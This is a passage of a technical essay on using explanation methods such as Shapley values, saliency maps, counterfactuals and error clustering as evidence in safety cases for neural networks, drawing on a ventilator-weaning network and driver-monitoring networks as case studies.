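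Afroogh and colleagues, including Ghassemi, go further and want qualified experts to certify a system by checking its outputs against established knowledge and real-world outcomes, using standard test protocols for each field and records of accuracy in different settings. Patients already take acetaminophen (paracetamol) safely although its mechanism is not fully understood, because clinical testing has shown that it works. Developers would still analyse the network's internals, but nobody would present the results to users as reasons for a decision.

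They also reject the compromise of having experts check the explanations. If an explanation is unfaithful, they write, approval merely creates "expert-endorsed misinformation". This seems right, and it also follows from the likelihood ratio, because an expert's approval cannot turn a heatmap that would have looked the same anyway into evidence.

Another of their arguments is less convincing because it treats faithfulness as all or nothing. They reason that if a stand-in matched the network completely, the network would already be understandable and the stand-in unnecessary, and that a stand-in that doesn't match needs its own explanation. But an explanation that leaves out most of the network's workings can still reveal that the network relies on a hospital's mark, which may be all a safety assessor needs to know.

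The main reply to the case for testing is that some faults do not show up in the test data. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. One argument it quotes is that AI models are not comparable to drugs, because a drug's effects often carry over from a trial to ordinary use, whereas a model may perform badly even at another hospital in the same city. For example, a model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it could not grade.

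The Thai example shows the limits of testing more than the value of explanations, since a heatmap made before deployment would not have revealed the lighting in a hospital nobody had visited. Blackman and Veerapen think examining how a developer chose and tested the training data is a better way to find such problems. They add that an explanation can sound rational when the result is wrong.

Explanations are more useful as evidence when the test data share the training data's fault. If the X-rays in both sets carry the hospital's mark, a network that relies on the mark will score as well as a sound one, or better. A good test score then has a likelihood ratio of about 1 with respect to this shortcut. A faithful heatmap could reveal that the network relies on the mark. So could a test on X-rays from another hospital, but someone has to suspect the mark before choosing a hospital that does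 not use it.

Cinà and colleagues call the choice between testing and explaining a "false dichotomy". They accept that explanations cannot replace a thorough evaluation, but note that clinical trials are slow and expensive and often study unrepresentative patients. An explanation may let a developer discard a clinically implausible model before a trial begins, or show which characteristics the trial should balance between its groups.

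For a safety case, this suggests using tests wherever they can measure the claim directly, and using explanations mainly to decide what else to test. If a heatmap points to the hospital's mark, the developer can cover the mark and see whether the output changes. That result is much stronger evidence than the heatmap. A heatmap that shows no shortcut does not justify skipping the test unless someone has measured how often the method and the reviewers miss such shortcuts.

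### Showing that an explanation is correct

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) sets out the views of a working group of certification specialists from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railway company SNCF and other organisations. For networks that finish learning before they enter service, the group wrote, a precise and correct explanation would allow a certification authority to assess the system with a proper understanding of its design. But the group also wrote that nobody could guarantee such an explanation, and that concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation was correct were "still lacking".

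They mentioned two possible ways forward. One was to reconstruct a causal model of how the network reaches its outputs, though they noted that engineers who could build a sufficiently complete model could use it in place of the network. The other was to attach a measure of confidence to each explanation. They left open how much explainability is needed for certification and when an explanation is acceptable.

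Researchers have made some progress on measures of confidence. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, an essay on AI assurance, describes a method called BayesSHAP that gives a range of uncertainty for each attribution score. This range can show a reviewer that a score rests on too few samples, but it does not rule out the kind of error that Lakkaraju and Bastani demonstrated, where two inputs are interchangeable in the data. The essay also notes that exact scores of this type are so hard to compute in general that developers can seldom guarantee a limit on an approximation's error. Researchers have also developed technical tests of faithfulness, which can show that some explanations are wrong.

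There still seems to be no accepted way to show that an explanation is right. EASA's 2024 guidance offers none, and in 2025 Cinà and colleagues, who defend explainable AI, conceded that there is no obvious ground truth for judging an explanation. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, lists instability, limited fidelity and insufficient clinical validation among the weaknesses of current methods.

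Because there is no accepted method, the developer has to argue for each explanation separately. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* proposes that the developer document what the method leaves out, the conditions under which the result is reliable, what would break those conditions, and the evidence that they hold now. For the weaning network's ranking, the developer might write that the scores are unreliable where two inputs rise and fall together, list the pairs that do this in the hospital's records, and report what happened when the team changed one input of each pair and left the other alone. The assessor could then check whether a pair such as bay number and ventilator mode was on the list.

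## Choosing and producing the explanation

A developer who has to argue separately that each explanation is true has good reason to ask first whether the system needs a deep network. A reviewer can read a short decision tree or a points score directly, so neither needs a separate explanation.

### A readable model or an explained network

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. In Rudin's usage, an explanation is a second model that imitates the first. Like Afroogh and colleagues, Rudin reasons that a perfect imitation could replace the network, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the network 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and the reader does not know which. Adding an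 explanation also means that anyone looking for faults has two models to check instead of one.

Many developers accept these drawbacks because they expect a readable model to be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed data set. The team gained more by reading the models to find and correct problems in the data.

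Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules has a similar error rate. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. The simpler model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error. But COMPAS is not a deep network, and Rudin thinks people could probably understand it if its owner published it. The example is therefore stronger evidence against secrecy and needless complexity than against deep learning.

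Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally good readable model exists. A weaker version of the proposal would only require developers to report how accurate the readable models were. Rudin concedes that readable models can take more computing time and expertise to build.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026) reply with performance figures in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They trained four kinds of black box, one of them a neural network, on 13 real data sets and measured the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The black boxes averaged 0.917. A readable model that adds up one curve for each input reached 0.900. They then built a predictor from only the black boxes' Shapley attributions, adding up each input's effect, and it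 reached 0.895. They conclude that a developer can keep the black box's accuracy and still show people nearly as much as the readable model would.

This argument is weaker for a safety case than it appears. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black boxes' remaining advantage to interactions between inputs, which additive explanations like this one cannot convey. A reviewer would therefore see roughly what the readable model does but little of what the black box does differently, and an unfamiliar fault could easily lie in that difference. Selbæk and Hammer say their results do not settle the debate.

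Other evidence is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate by only a limited margin. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested readable methods on 216 tables of real data. On the 79 that called for a yes-or-no prediction, no method was reliably the best. A developer who tries one readable model and finds it worse therefore has only weak evidence that a deep network is needed.

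Deep networks have a clearer advantage on images. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024), a study from Rudin's own group, presents a simplified, readable version of Mirai, a deep network that predicts breast cancer from mammograms. The simplified version relies on differences between the left and right breast. Its AUC was 0.79 for cancer within one year, against 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 for cancer within five years, against 0.71. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the gap was larger for African American women, so making the model readable may worsen predictions more for some patients than for others.

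Some researchers are trying to avoid the choice. *XNNTab* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal activity as features that people may be able to name, and reports little loss of accuracy on tabular data. For now, the sensible course for a system like the weaning network is probably Rudin's weaker proposal, which is to train several readable models on the same data and compare their results with the network's. The assessor can then judge whether the network avoids enough dangerous errors to justify the extra difficulty of checking it.

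### Shapley values

If the developer chooses a deep network, the reader's safety question should determine which explanation to produce. Shapley values suit a question such as "How much did each reading contribute to the difference between this patient's output and a baseline patient's?" They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the inputs are the players and the network's output is the winnings. SHAP is a popular family of methods for estimating Shapley values.

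In an invented example, a network takes two inputs, a patient's sedation level and whether the patient has passed a trial of breathing unaided, and outputs the probability that the patient is ready for extubation. For the baseline patient, who is heavily sedated and has not passed the trial, the output is 0.2. The output is 0.5 with heavy sedation and a successful trial, 0.3 with light sedation and no successful trial, and 0.9 with light sedation and a successful trial.

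The method explains the 0.9 by starting from the baseline and introducing the patient's real values one at a time. Each input's contribution depends on which input is introduced first, so the method averages the contributions over both orders.

| Order | Contribution of the trial | Contribution of light sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Trial first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Sedation first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
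| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.7, exactly the difference between this patient's output and the baseline's. For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Here v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have the patient's real values, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

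In the example, the trial alone adds 0.3 to the output and light sedation alone adds 0.1. With both, the output is 0.9 rather than 0.6, because the combination adds a further 0.3. The Shapley method gives half of this interaction to each input, so the trial gets 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45 and sedation gets 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. A bar chart would show only these two totals, not the interaction.

This can conceal a difference that matters for safety. A second network might output 0.2 at baseline, 0.65 with the trial alone, 0.45 with light sedation alone and 0.9 with both. The two inputs do not interact in this network, yet their Shapley values are also 0.45 and 0.25. For a heavily sedated patient who has passed the trial, the first network gives 0.5 and the second 0.65. With a threshold of 0.6, only the second would recommend removing the tube. A reviewer who suspects such a problem should ask for the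 output for each combination of inputs, or for separate interaction scores.

The developer also has to decide how to leave an input out. The software may substitute a baseline value or draw values from other patients, and this choice can change the scores. When inputs are related, a substitution can create an impossible patient, such as one who takes 24 spontaneous breaths a minute while the airflow record shows none. An exact calculation for 25 inputs would need more than 33 million combinations for each patient, so general-purpose software estimates the scores from a sample of them.

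### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

An image may have hundreds of thousands of inputs, so developers often use gradients instead. The gradient for a pixel measures how fast the output would change if the pixel changed slightly, and a computer can calculate the gradients for all pixels in a single pass back through the network. But if the output has risen and then leveled off, the gradient is close to zero even for a pixel that did much to raise the output.

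Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, often a black image, to the real one. The score for input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

where F is the network's output, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In practice, the software calculates gradients at several points along the line and averages them. The scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, apart from a small error of approximation.

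The formula F = 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.1b + 0.3ab reproduces the first two-input network, where a stands for the trial and b for light sedation. When both are 1, the gradients are 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1.0, although the output rose by only 0.7. Averaging the gradients along the straight line from a = b = 0 to a = b = 1 gives 0.45 and 0.25. These are the same as the Shapley values, so they don't show the interaction either. The two methods can give different values for other networks.

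Integrated gradients score each input by how much it moved the output away from the output for a baseline. The scores depend on the baseline, because an input that equals its baseline value always scores zero. With a black baseline, a dark area of a chest X-ray can score close to zero. Air around a collapsed lung looks dark, so the heatmap could leave out the area the network used.

Grad-CAM, another common method for images, produces a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. This layer consists of a set of grids, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of a label's score with respect to every cell, averages the gradients within each grid to get a weight, and adds up the weighted grids:

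wₖ = average over all cells of ∂y/∂Aₖ

heatmap = max(0, Σ wₖAₖ)

Here y is the label's score and Aₖ is grid k. The software then stretches the result over the image. For an image 224 pixels wide, the grid is often 7 cells wide, so each cell is about 32 pixels wide and the result may not separate a small hospital mark from its surroundings. Setting negative values to zero also removes the regions that counted against the label.

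Both methods normally explain one label at a time. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out that people often want a comparison, such as why a network chose "husky" and not "shih-tzu". A radiologist may want to know why a network chose pneumonia over heart failure. Either condition can cloud the lungs, so a heatmap for pneumonia alone may highlight signs of either. To compare the two labels, the developer can apply the method to the difference between their scores. Rudin, whose husky and flute maps looked almost the same, also criticises the habit of showing heatmaps only for the correct label. A reviewer should ask to see maps for some wrong labels too.

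### Counterfactuals

A clinician may care less about scores than about what would have to be different for the network to change its answer. A counterfactual method searches for the closest such input:

minimise d(x, c), subject to f(c) being the other answer

where x is the original input, c is the changed one, f is the network and d measures the distance between them. If d counts the changed inputs, the method looks for the fewest changes. If it adds up their sizes, it still tends to change only a few. The developer must put the inputs on a common scale first, and in doing so decides, for example, how many heartbeats a minute are equivalent to one unit of airway pressure. The developer also usually forbids changes to fixed facts such as age.

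One patient can have many counterfactuals, and showing only one may give the false impression that it is the only way to change the prediction. Some programs therefore produce several that differ from one another. Rudin objects that the smallest change is not the same for everyone. A change that is easy for one person may be difficult for another, and the software has no information about how difficult each change is for a given person.

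A counterfactual also describes a change in the network's input, and making that change may not improve the patient's condition. If the network responds to a lower ventilator pressure, a clinician could change its output by lowering the pressure, but this would not improve the patient's lungs and might harm them.

### Influential training examples

A developer investigating an error may want to know which training cases contributed to it. The direct method is to remove a case, retrain the network and see how its output changes, but the developer would have to repeat this for every case. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

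Training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss L, a measure of error, over n training cases. Suppose the developer gives training case z slightly more weight. The influence of that extra weight on the loss for a test case t is approximately

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) shows how the loss on case z would change if each parameter moved a little, and ∇L(t) does the same for the test case t. H measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction around the trained parameters. If extra weight on z would raise the loss on t, I is positive and z is a harmful example for that test case; if it would lower the loss, z is helpful. Removing z changes the loss on t by roughly −I(z, t)/n.

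The method produces a list of cases, but someone still has to work out what is wrong with them. A clerk may have recorded the wrong outcome, or the cases may come from a kind of patient that is rare in the data. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a well-defined minimum. Deep networks often do not meet this condition, so it is best to check a few of the estimates by retraining. Because the method considers one case at a time, it can miss the combined effect of many similar records that each matter very little alone.

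### Concepts

TCAV is one method for producing concept explanations. For example, clinicians might collect X-rays with and without fluid on the lung. The developer finds the direction in the network's internal activity that best separates the two sets, then measures whether a small step in that direction raises the score for a diagnosis. The TCAV score is the share of images for which the step raises that score. Jia and colleagues suggest such methods for images because highlighted regions may not correspond to ideas that clinicians use. But the method tests only the concepts that someone thought of, and a poor set of examples may capture something other than the intended concept, such as the type of X-ray machine.

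### The ventilator-weaning study

Jia and colleagues used attributions, counterfactuals and influential examples on their weaning network. *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jia, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team built it. They started with 8,860 admissions of ventilated patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. They excluded children and patients who died in hospital, which left 7,328 admissions. They then removed 4,643 with missing or wrong values for at least one of the 25 inputs, 137 with less than eight hours of ventilation, and 249 with a failed extubation, in which clinicians had to put the tube back within 48 hours. Of the remaining 2,299 admissions, they used 1,839 to train the network, 229 to tune it and 231 to test it.

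These exclusions matter for safety because the main hazard is removing the tube too early, and the 249 failed extubations probably include many cases where this happened. A test that leaves out these patients cannot show how often the network would have rated them as ready. The team could have given the network these patients' readings from the last hour before extubation and counted its errors.

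The network has four convolutional layers and a further layer of 128 units. For each hour it outputs a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 means the patient should stay on the ventilator. In 2022 Jia and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.923, against 0.827 for logistic regression, a readable model that adds up weighted inputs. They said they chose the network because of this gap, and would have preferred a readable model if one had performed similarly. The 2021 results are less clear-cut.

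| Model | Accuracy, 2021 | Recall, 2021 | AUC, 2021 | AUC, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 86% | 86% | 0.94 | 0.923 |
| Logistic regression | 82% | 84% | 0.83 | 0.827 |
| Decision tree | 81% | 74% | 0.74 | 0.808 |
| Random forest (many trees) | 87% | 77% | 0.77 | 0.748 |
| Support vector machine | 70% | 61% | 0.61 | 0.826 |
| Simpler neural network | 85% | 76% | 0.76 | 0.784 |

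The random forest was slightly more accurate than the convolutional network. Also, for every model except the convolutional network, the 2021 AUC nearly equals the recall, the share of true cases the model found. This would happen if the team had calculated those AUCs from yes-or-no answers, which usually give a lower AUC, and the convolutional network's from its probabilities. This is only an inference from the figures, but if it is right, a fair comparison between the network and logistic regression might be closer to 0.86 against 0.84. An assessor should ask for a recalculation before accepting that the network clearly outperforms readable models.

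Jia and colleagues used influence functions to examine whether failed extubations belonged in the training data. They trained one network with these cases and one without, and found only a slight difference in accuracy. They then picked a test patient on whom the networks disagreed. The network trained without failed extubations correctly predicted that ventilation should continue, while the other rated the patient as ready for extubation. Three of the 15 training examples that most harmed that network's prediction came from failed extubations. The team took this as a reason to exclude such patients from the training data.

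The evidence is weak because it concerns only one patient. In the 2021 data, about a tenth of the otherwise eligible admissions were failed extubations, so finding one or two among the 15 by chance would not be surprising. The method did lead the team to a reasonable suspicion, since a patient whose extubation failed may have been a bad example of readiness. They could have checked it by comparing the two networks' errors on many patients.

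**Feature ranking.** The team ranked the inputs with DeepLIFT, a method closely related to integrated gradients that compares the network's internal activity for a given input with its activity for a reference input. They used the lowest value of every input as the reference and averaged the scores over the whole data set. The top five were the sedation score, the fraction of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Several of these correspond to entries in a published weaning checklist, which begins with the patient being "cooperative and pain free".

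The choice of reference makes the near-zero scores for age, gender and ethnicity less reassuring. Jia and colleagues rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1, so any input at its minimum automatically scores zero. In their example patient, the rate of spontaneous breathing was 0 and so was its score, though they note that this rate might matter for other patients. If the data recorded gender as 0 or 1, everyone in one group would score zero for gender however the network used it. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out in an average. A reviewer worried about gender would learn more by changing only that input and comparing the outputs.

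**Counterfactual distance.** Jia and colleagues also proposed using counterfactuals to measure robustness. They argued that a network is harder to fool if the nearest input that produces a different answer is far away. They tried this on the case of a 78-year-old woman for whom the network's output was 0.93, strongly in favour of continued ventilation. A program called DiCE produced three counterfactuals that would change the answer, two by changing five inputs and one by changing nine. All three lowered the pressure that the ventilator maintains between breaths from 10 to 5, switched the ventilator mode and added a successful breathing trial.

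The team took the minimum of five changes as a sign of robustness for this patient, but said they would need to examine many more patients to judge the network. The program may not have found the nearest counterfactual, however. The counterfactual with nine changes lowered the woman's arterial oxygen pressure from 124 to 118, and reversing this change moved the output only from 0.168 to 0.169. The change was therefore unnecessary, and the true minimum could be lower than five. A long distance is not always good either, because a safe network ought to change its answer if one vital reading suddenly becomes dangerous.

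The counterfactuals suggest another problem, which the team did not discuss. The team intended the network to prompt clinicians to begin a breathing trial, yet in all three counterfactuals the patient had already completed one. If the network generally rates patients as ready only after a successful trial, its advice will often come too late to be useful. Three examples for one patient cannot establish this, but the developer could test it by removing the trial result from many patients' inputs.

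Jia and colleagues concluded that explanations are valuable for assuring safety but not sufficient by themselves. They accepted Rudin's point that an explanation produced afterwards cannot be completely faithful. They also called for agreed measures of explanation quality and more studies with users.

Since 2022, researchers have developed better ways to test the choices behind such a study. Billa and colleagues' comparison includes explainable boosting machines, which are interpretable models that learn a curve for each input and can be more flexible than logistic regression. Jia and colleagues did not try an explainable boosting machine, so their results don't show whether a better interpretable model would have matched the network. Selbæk and Hammer found that two established measures of explanation quality usually rated a deliberately damaged explanation above the intact one, so the choice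 of measure matters too.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Mechanical Ventilation Weaning Success*, a 2024 review, lists other neural networks with AUCs from about 0.80 to 0.94, compared with 0.923 here, but they predict different outcomes and so cannot be ranked by these figures. *Limitations of Retrospective Machine Learning Models for Predicting Tracheostomy After Cardiac Surgery* (2026) warns that models trained on an outcome that depends on local practice and clinicians' judgement will probably fail on other groups of patients. The time at which a Boston clinician removed a tube also depends on local practice and judgement. A sensible ranking of inputs may therefore show that the network has learned how one hospital decides, without showing that those decisions were the safest.

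## Grouping a network's errors so that safety engineers can judge them

A heatmap explains one output, but a safety engineer usually needs to know what many wrong outputs have in common. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues worked on this problem with IEE, a Luxembourg company that makes car sensors, in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020). One of their networks takes an image of a driver's eye and outputs one of eight gaze directions. It was right on 96% of 132,630 simulated test images, which left 5,371 errors. Spending a minute on each error's heatmap would take an engineer about 90 hours.

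Even then, the engineer would not have the list of dangerous situations that a hazard analysis requires. Two safety standards for road vehicles, ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, require developers to identify such situations and plan countermeasures. An engineer can estimate how often drivers turn their heads so far that one eye is hidden, but nobody can estimate how often "high scores around the eyelid" occur on the road.

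This duty remains even when the test score is high. The simulator that produced the eye images spread head angles evenly between fully right and fully left, so few images showed a head turned all the way to either side. The network could fail on most of those images and still score well.

### How HUDD groups errors

HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs) groups errors that have similar heatmaps. If a network goes wrong for the same reason on two images, the same neurons have probably contributed to both outputs.

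The software first runs the network on a labelled test set and keeps the images the network gets wrong. For each of these images, it computes heatmaps of the network's internal layers, using a method that passes the output's score backwards and divides it among the neurons that contributed. Each heatmap is a table of neuron scores, with 169 × 256 entries for one layer of the gaze network. The team chose internal layers because these layers tend to filter out irrelevant details such as the background.

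The software then measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps A and B in a layer:

d(A, B) = √ Σ (Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)²

Each image starts as its own cluster, and the software repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. It chooses the number of clusters beyond which further splitting would make them only slightly tighter. It repeats this for every layer and keeps the result from the layer with the tightest clusters.

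Engineers now look at a few images from each cluster and name what they share. The software can also play a cluster as an animation at about 100 images a minute. In some of the gaze network's clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze lay close to the border between two directions. One cluster showed eyes looking straight at the centre, for which the network had no label. Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022) point out in *HUDD* that such causes need different remedies. More training images may help with borderline cases, but a missing label requires a change to the network, and an impossible face requires a better simulator.

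The engineers next judge how likely each situation is and how much harm it could do. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that detects children left in cars. Bags in child seats may often cause errors, but these are only false alarms. A gaze network may be wrong less often, but failing to detect an inattentive driver may do much more harm.

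Finally, HUDD helps to choose images for retraining. The developer collects new, unlabelled images, and HUDD selects those closest to the known errors, with a quota for each cluster. For the gaze network, it selected 1,615 of 72,500 images, so engineers would have to label only those. HUDD then duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, so that rare causes of error also influence the retraining.

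### The evaluation of HUDD

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks, four with simulated images and two (eyeglasses and traffic signs) with real ones. They compared HUDD's retraining with two simpler strategies that used the same number of labelled images. One retrained the network on randomly selected images, and the other retrained it on only the randomly selected images that it got wrong.

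| Network | Errors | Clusters | Accuracy before | After HUDD | After the better simple strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Eyes open or closed | 506 | 14 | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |
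| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |

The largest gain in accuracy was 30 points, for facial landmarks, but a random selection of images achieved almost 29. Clustering added between 0.3 and 2.1 points over random selection. Even these figures may overstate its benefit, because HUDD chose images that resembled errors in the test set and the team then measured accuracy on the same test set. An assessor would also want the error rate for each dangerous situation, since overall accuracy can rise while a rare situation gets no safer.

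The clusters are more useful for reducing the engineers' work. At five images per cluster, engineers would look at between 1.5% and 23% of the errors. It is harder to establish whether they would find the right causes, because nobody knows for certain why a network failed. The team used the simulator's settings as a substitute for known causes and listed values likely to produce errors, such as the angles that separate two gaze directions. A cluster passed if, for one of these settings, its images varied much less than usual and their average was close to a listed value.

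For gaze, 13 of 15 clusters passed (the paper elsewhere counts 16), as did 8 of 14 for open or closed eyes and 15 of 17 for head position. The team could not score the other three networks this way. The test was fairly lenient. The gaze borders are 45° apart and an average within about 11° of one counted as close, so a tight cluster at a random angle would pass half the time. But some clusters failed even though they were useful discoveries. The two failed head-position clusters contained faces with visible white teeth, which the training images lacked and nobody had listed as a cause.

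Fahmy and colleagues wrote that HUDD identified all the distinct causes of error. A later paper from the project, *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), found that HUDD's clusters covered only 71% of the listed values for gaze, 50% for open or closed eyes and 60% for head position.

Practising engineers played only a small part in these evaluations. IEE's engineers decided how large a landmark error had to be to count, and agreed that 71 clusters were worth inspecting for such a complex task. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* tested whether people can name a cluster's cause, using 19 doctoral students. Each student looked at sets of 5, 10 and 15 images from different clusters and picked the common feature from a list. Seventeen students were right with five images, 16 with ten, and 14 with fifteen.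 The differences could easily be due to chance, but the results give no reason to show more than five images.

The researchers did not recruit engineers because they doubted they could find enough people who knew both safety and deep networks, since experts in one seldom know the other. Specialists at IEE, including safety engineers, confirmed in meetings that the results were useful, but this is weaker evidence than a test would have been. The students also had an easier task than an engineer would, because the correct description was already on their list.

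### Clustering with and without heatmaps

Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 ways of clustering images on six networks, including one for steering and one for locating other cars. They used seeded faults so that they would know the true cause of each failure. To seed a fault, they altered images that the networks had handled correctly until the networks failed, for example by adding blur, darkness, sunglasses or a hand in front of the face. They measured each cluster's *purity*, the share of its images that had its most common fault, and *coverage*, the share of faults that made up at least 90% of some cluster.

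The recommended method groups images using descriptions from VGG16, a network that other researchers had trained on ordinary photographs, rather than heatmaps. A program called UMAP shortens the descriptions while keeping similar images close together. Another, DBSCAN, then forms clusters where images are densely packed and sets isolated ones aside as noise. Average purity was 94.3% and coverage was 96.7%.

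Attaoui and colleagues think heatmaps did worse because many of the faults affected the whole image. Two blurred faces with shadows in different places may produce quite different heatmaps, although blur caused both errors. But the other steps mattered at least as much. On the three networks for gaze, eye closure and head position, replacing an older method of reducing the data's dimensions with UMAP raised one heatmap method's purity from 55% to 99% and its coverage from 25% to 96%.

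The improved heatmap method again produced the purest clusters on the three networks' original errors, as opposed to seeded faults, at 92% against 87% for the recommended method. Its coverage was lower, at 91% against 100%. Attaoui and colleagues prioritize coverage, which seems right for safety work because an impure cluster makes the engineer's job harder, but a situation that no cluster reveals may never enter the hazard analysis.

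The recommended clusters show what failing images look like. They contain no information about how the network under test reached its outputs, because VGG16 is a separate network. An assessor may be able to identify a hazard from them, but could not use them to support a claim about which features the tested network relies on.

### Testing the name of a cluster

The name an engineer gives a cluster is a guess about why the network failed. All five images may show a driver in glasses because most drivers in the test set wore glasses, including those the network got right. To test the guess, the engineer has to check whether the network fails more often when the named condition is present.

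*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) presents SEDE, a method that automates much of this. SEDE starts from HUDD's clusters of real photographs and searches for simulator settings that produce similar images. It then looks for images on which the network fails and nearly identical ones on which the network succeeds. A program uses these pairs to learn a rule, such as "the network fails if the head is turned more than 50.34°".

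The researchers tested each rule on 500 new simulated images. For 25 of 26 rules, the network was significantly less accurate than on random images. One head-position network scored 87% on random images and between 6% and 80% on images that matched its rules. HUDD had found 31 clusters, but the simulator could not reproduce four of them. The researchers found no failing images for a fifth, possibly because its cause was jewellery, which the simulator could not draw, so they dropped it.

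The rules hold for simulated images but may not hold for real ones. The same head-position network was right on only 52% of real photographs, so the simulator evidently left out much of what makes photographs difficult. All the photographs in that test showed the same person, so an engineer would need to confirm an important rule with photographs of many drivers.

Where no simulator exists, a developer can test descriptions in ordinary language. *What could go wrong?* (2024) starts with a large set of sentences about objects and conditions that an image might show. It selects a sentence s as a description of a failure if

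average performance on all images − average performance on images that match s > β

where β is a margin chosen in advance. This builds the comparison with successful cases into the method, but it can find only conditions that one of the sentences describes.

### From a cluster to a hazard-log entry

A hazard log is a project's running list of hazards, their causes and what the team has done about them. In an invented example, a driver monitor should warn drivers who look away from the road. It makes 400 errors in testing, 30 of which form a cluster. An engineer views five images from the cluster and sees heads turned far to one side, with light falling across the face.

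The cause could be the turned head, the light or both. The engineer therefore produces 500 new images for each case. The network is wrong on 5% of the images with side light alone, 12% of those with a turned head alone and 45% of those with both. In 30% of the images with both, it wrongly reports that the driver is watching the road, which is the dangerous error.

The cluster contains 7.5% of the test errors, but this does not show how common the condition is on the road, because the test images do not reflect ordinary driving. The engineer checks recorded journeys and finds the condition during 0.5% of driving time, or 18 seconds an hour. The monitor would miss an inattentive driver for about 0.30 × 18 = 5.4 seconds an hour. Successive video frames look alike, so the errors may be consecutive, which is more dangerous than the same number of isolated errors.

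| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | No warning while the driver looks away from the road |
| Triggering condition | Head turned more than 60°, with light from the side |
| Evidence | 45% errors on 500 new images, against 12% and 5% with only one of the two conditions |
| Exposure | 18 seconds per hour of driving, from recorded journeys |
| Dangerous errors | 30% of images, or about 5.4 seconds per hour |
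| Severity | Possible fatal collision |
| Action | Add a camera at another angle; retrain; repeat the test on images not used in retraining |
| Status | Open |

### Failures that form no cluster

All these methods start from errors already observed. If no driver in the test set wears an eye patch, no eye-patch cluster will form, however badly the network handles eye patches. Errors that do occur may still be too few to form a cluster. Attaoui and colleagues repeated their comparison on the eight best methods, varying how often each fault occurred. The recommended method covered all the common faults but only 85% of the less common ones, and no method did well when a fault accounted for less than 5% of the errors.

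The engineer should look through the images that the clustering software labels as noise, at least when there are few enough to review. It also helps to list plausible driving conditions before anyone sees the clusters. The engineer can then count the test images that show each condition and record any condition with too few images in the hazard log as untested.

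## Checking that the explanation is true of the network

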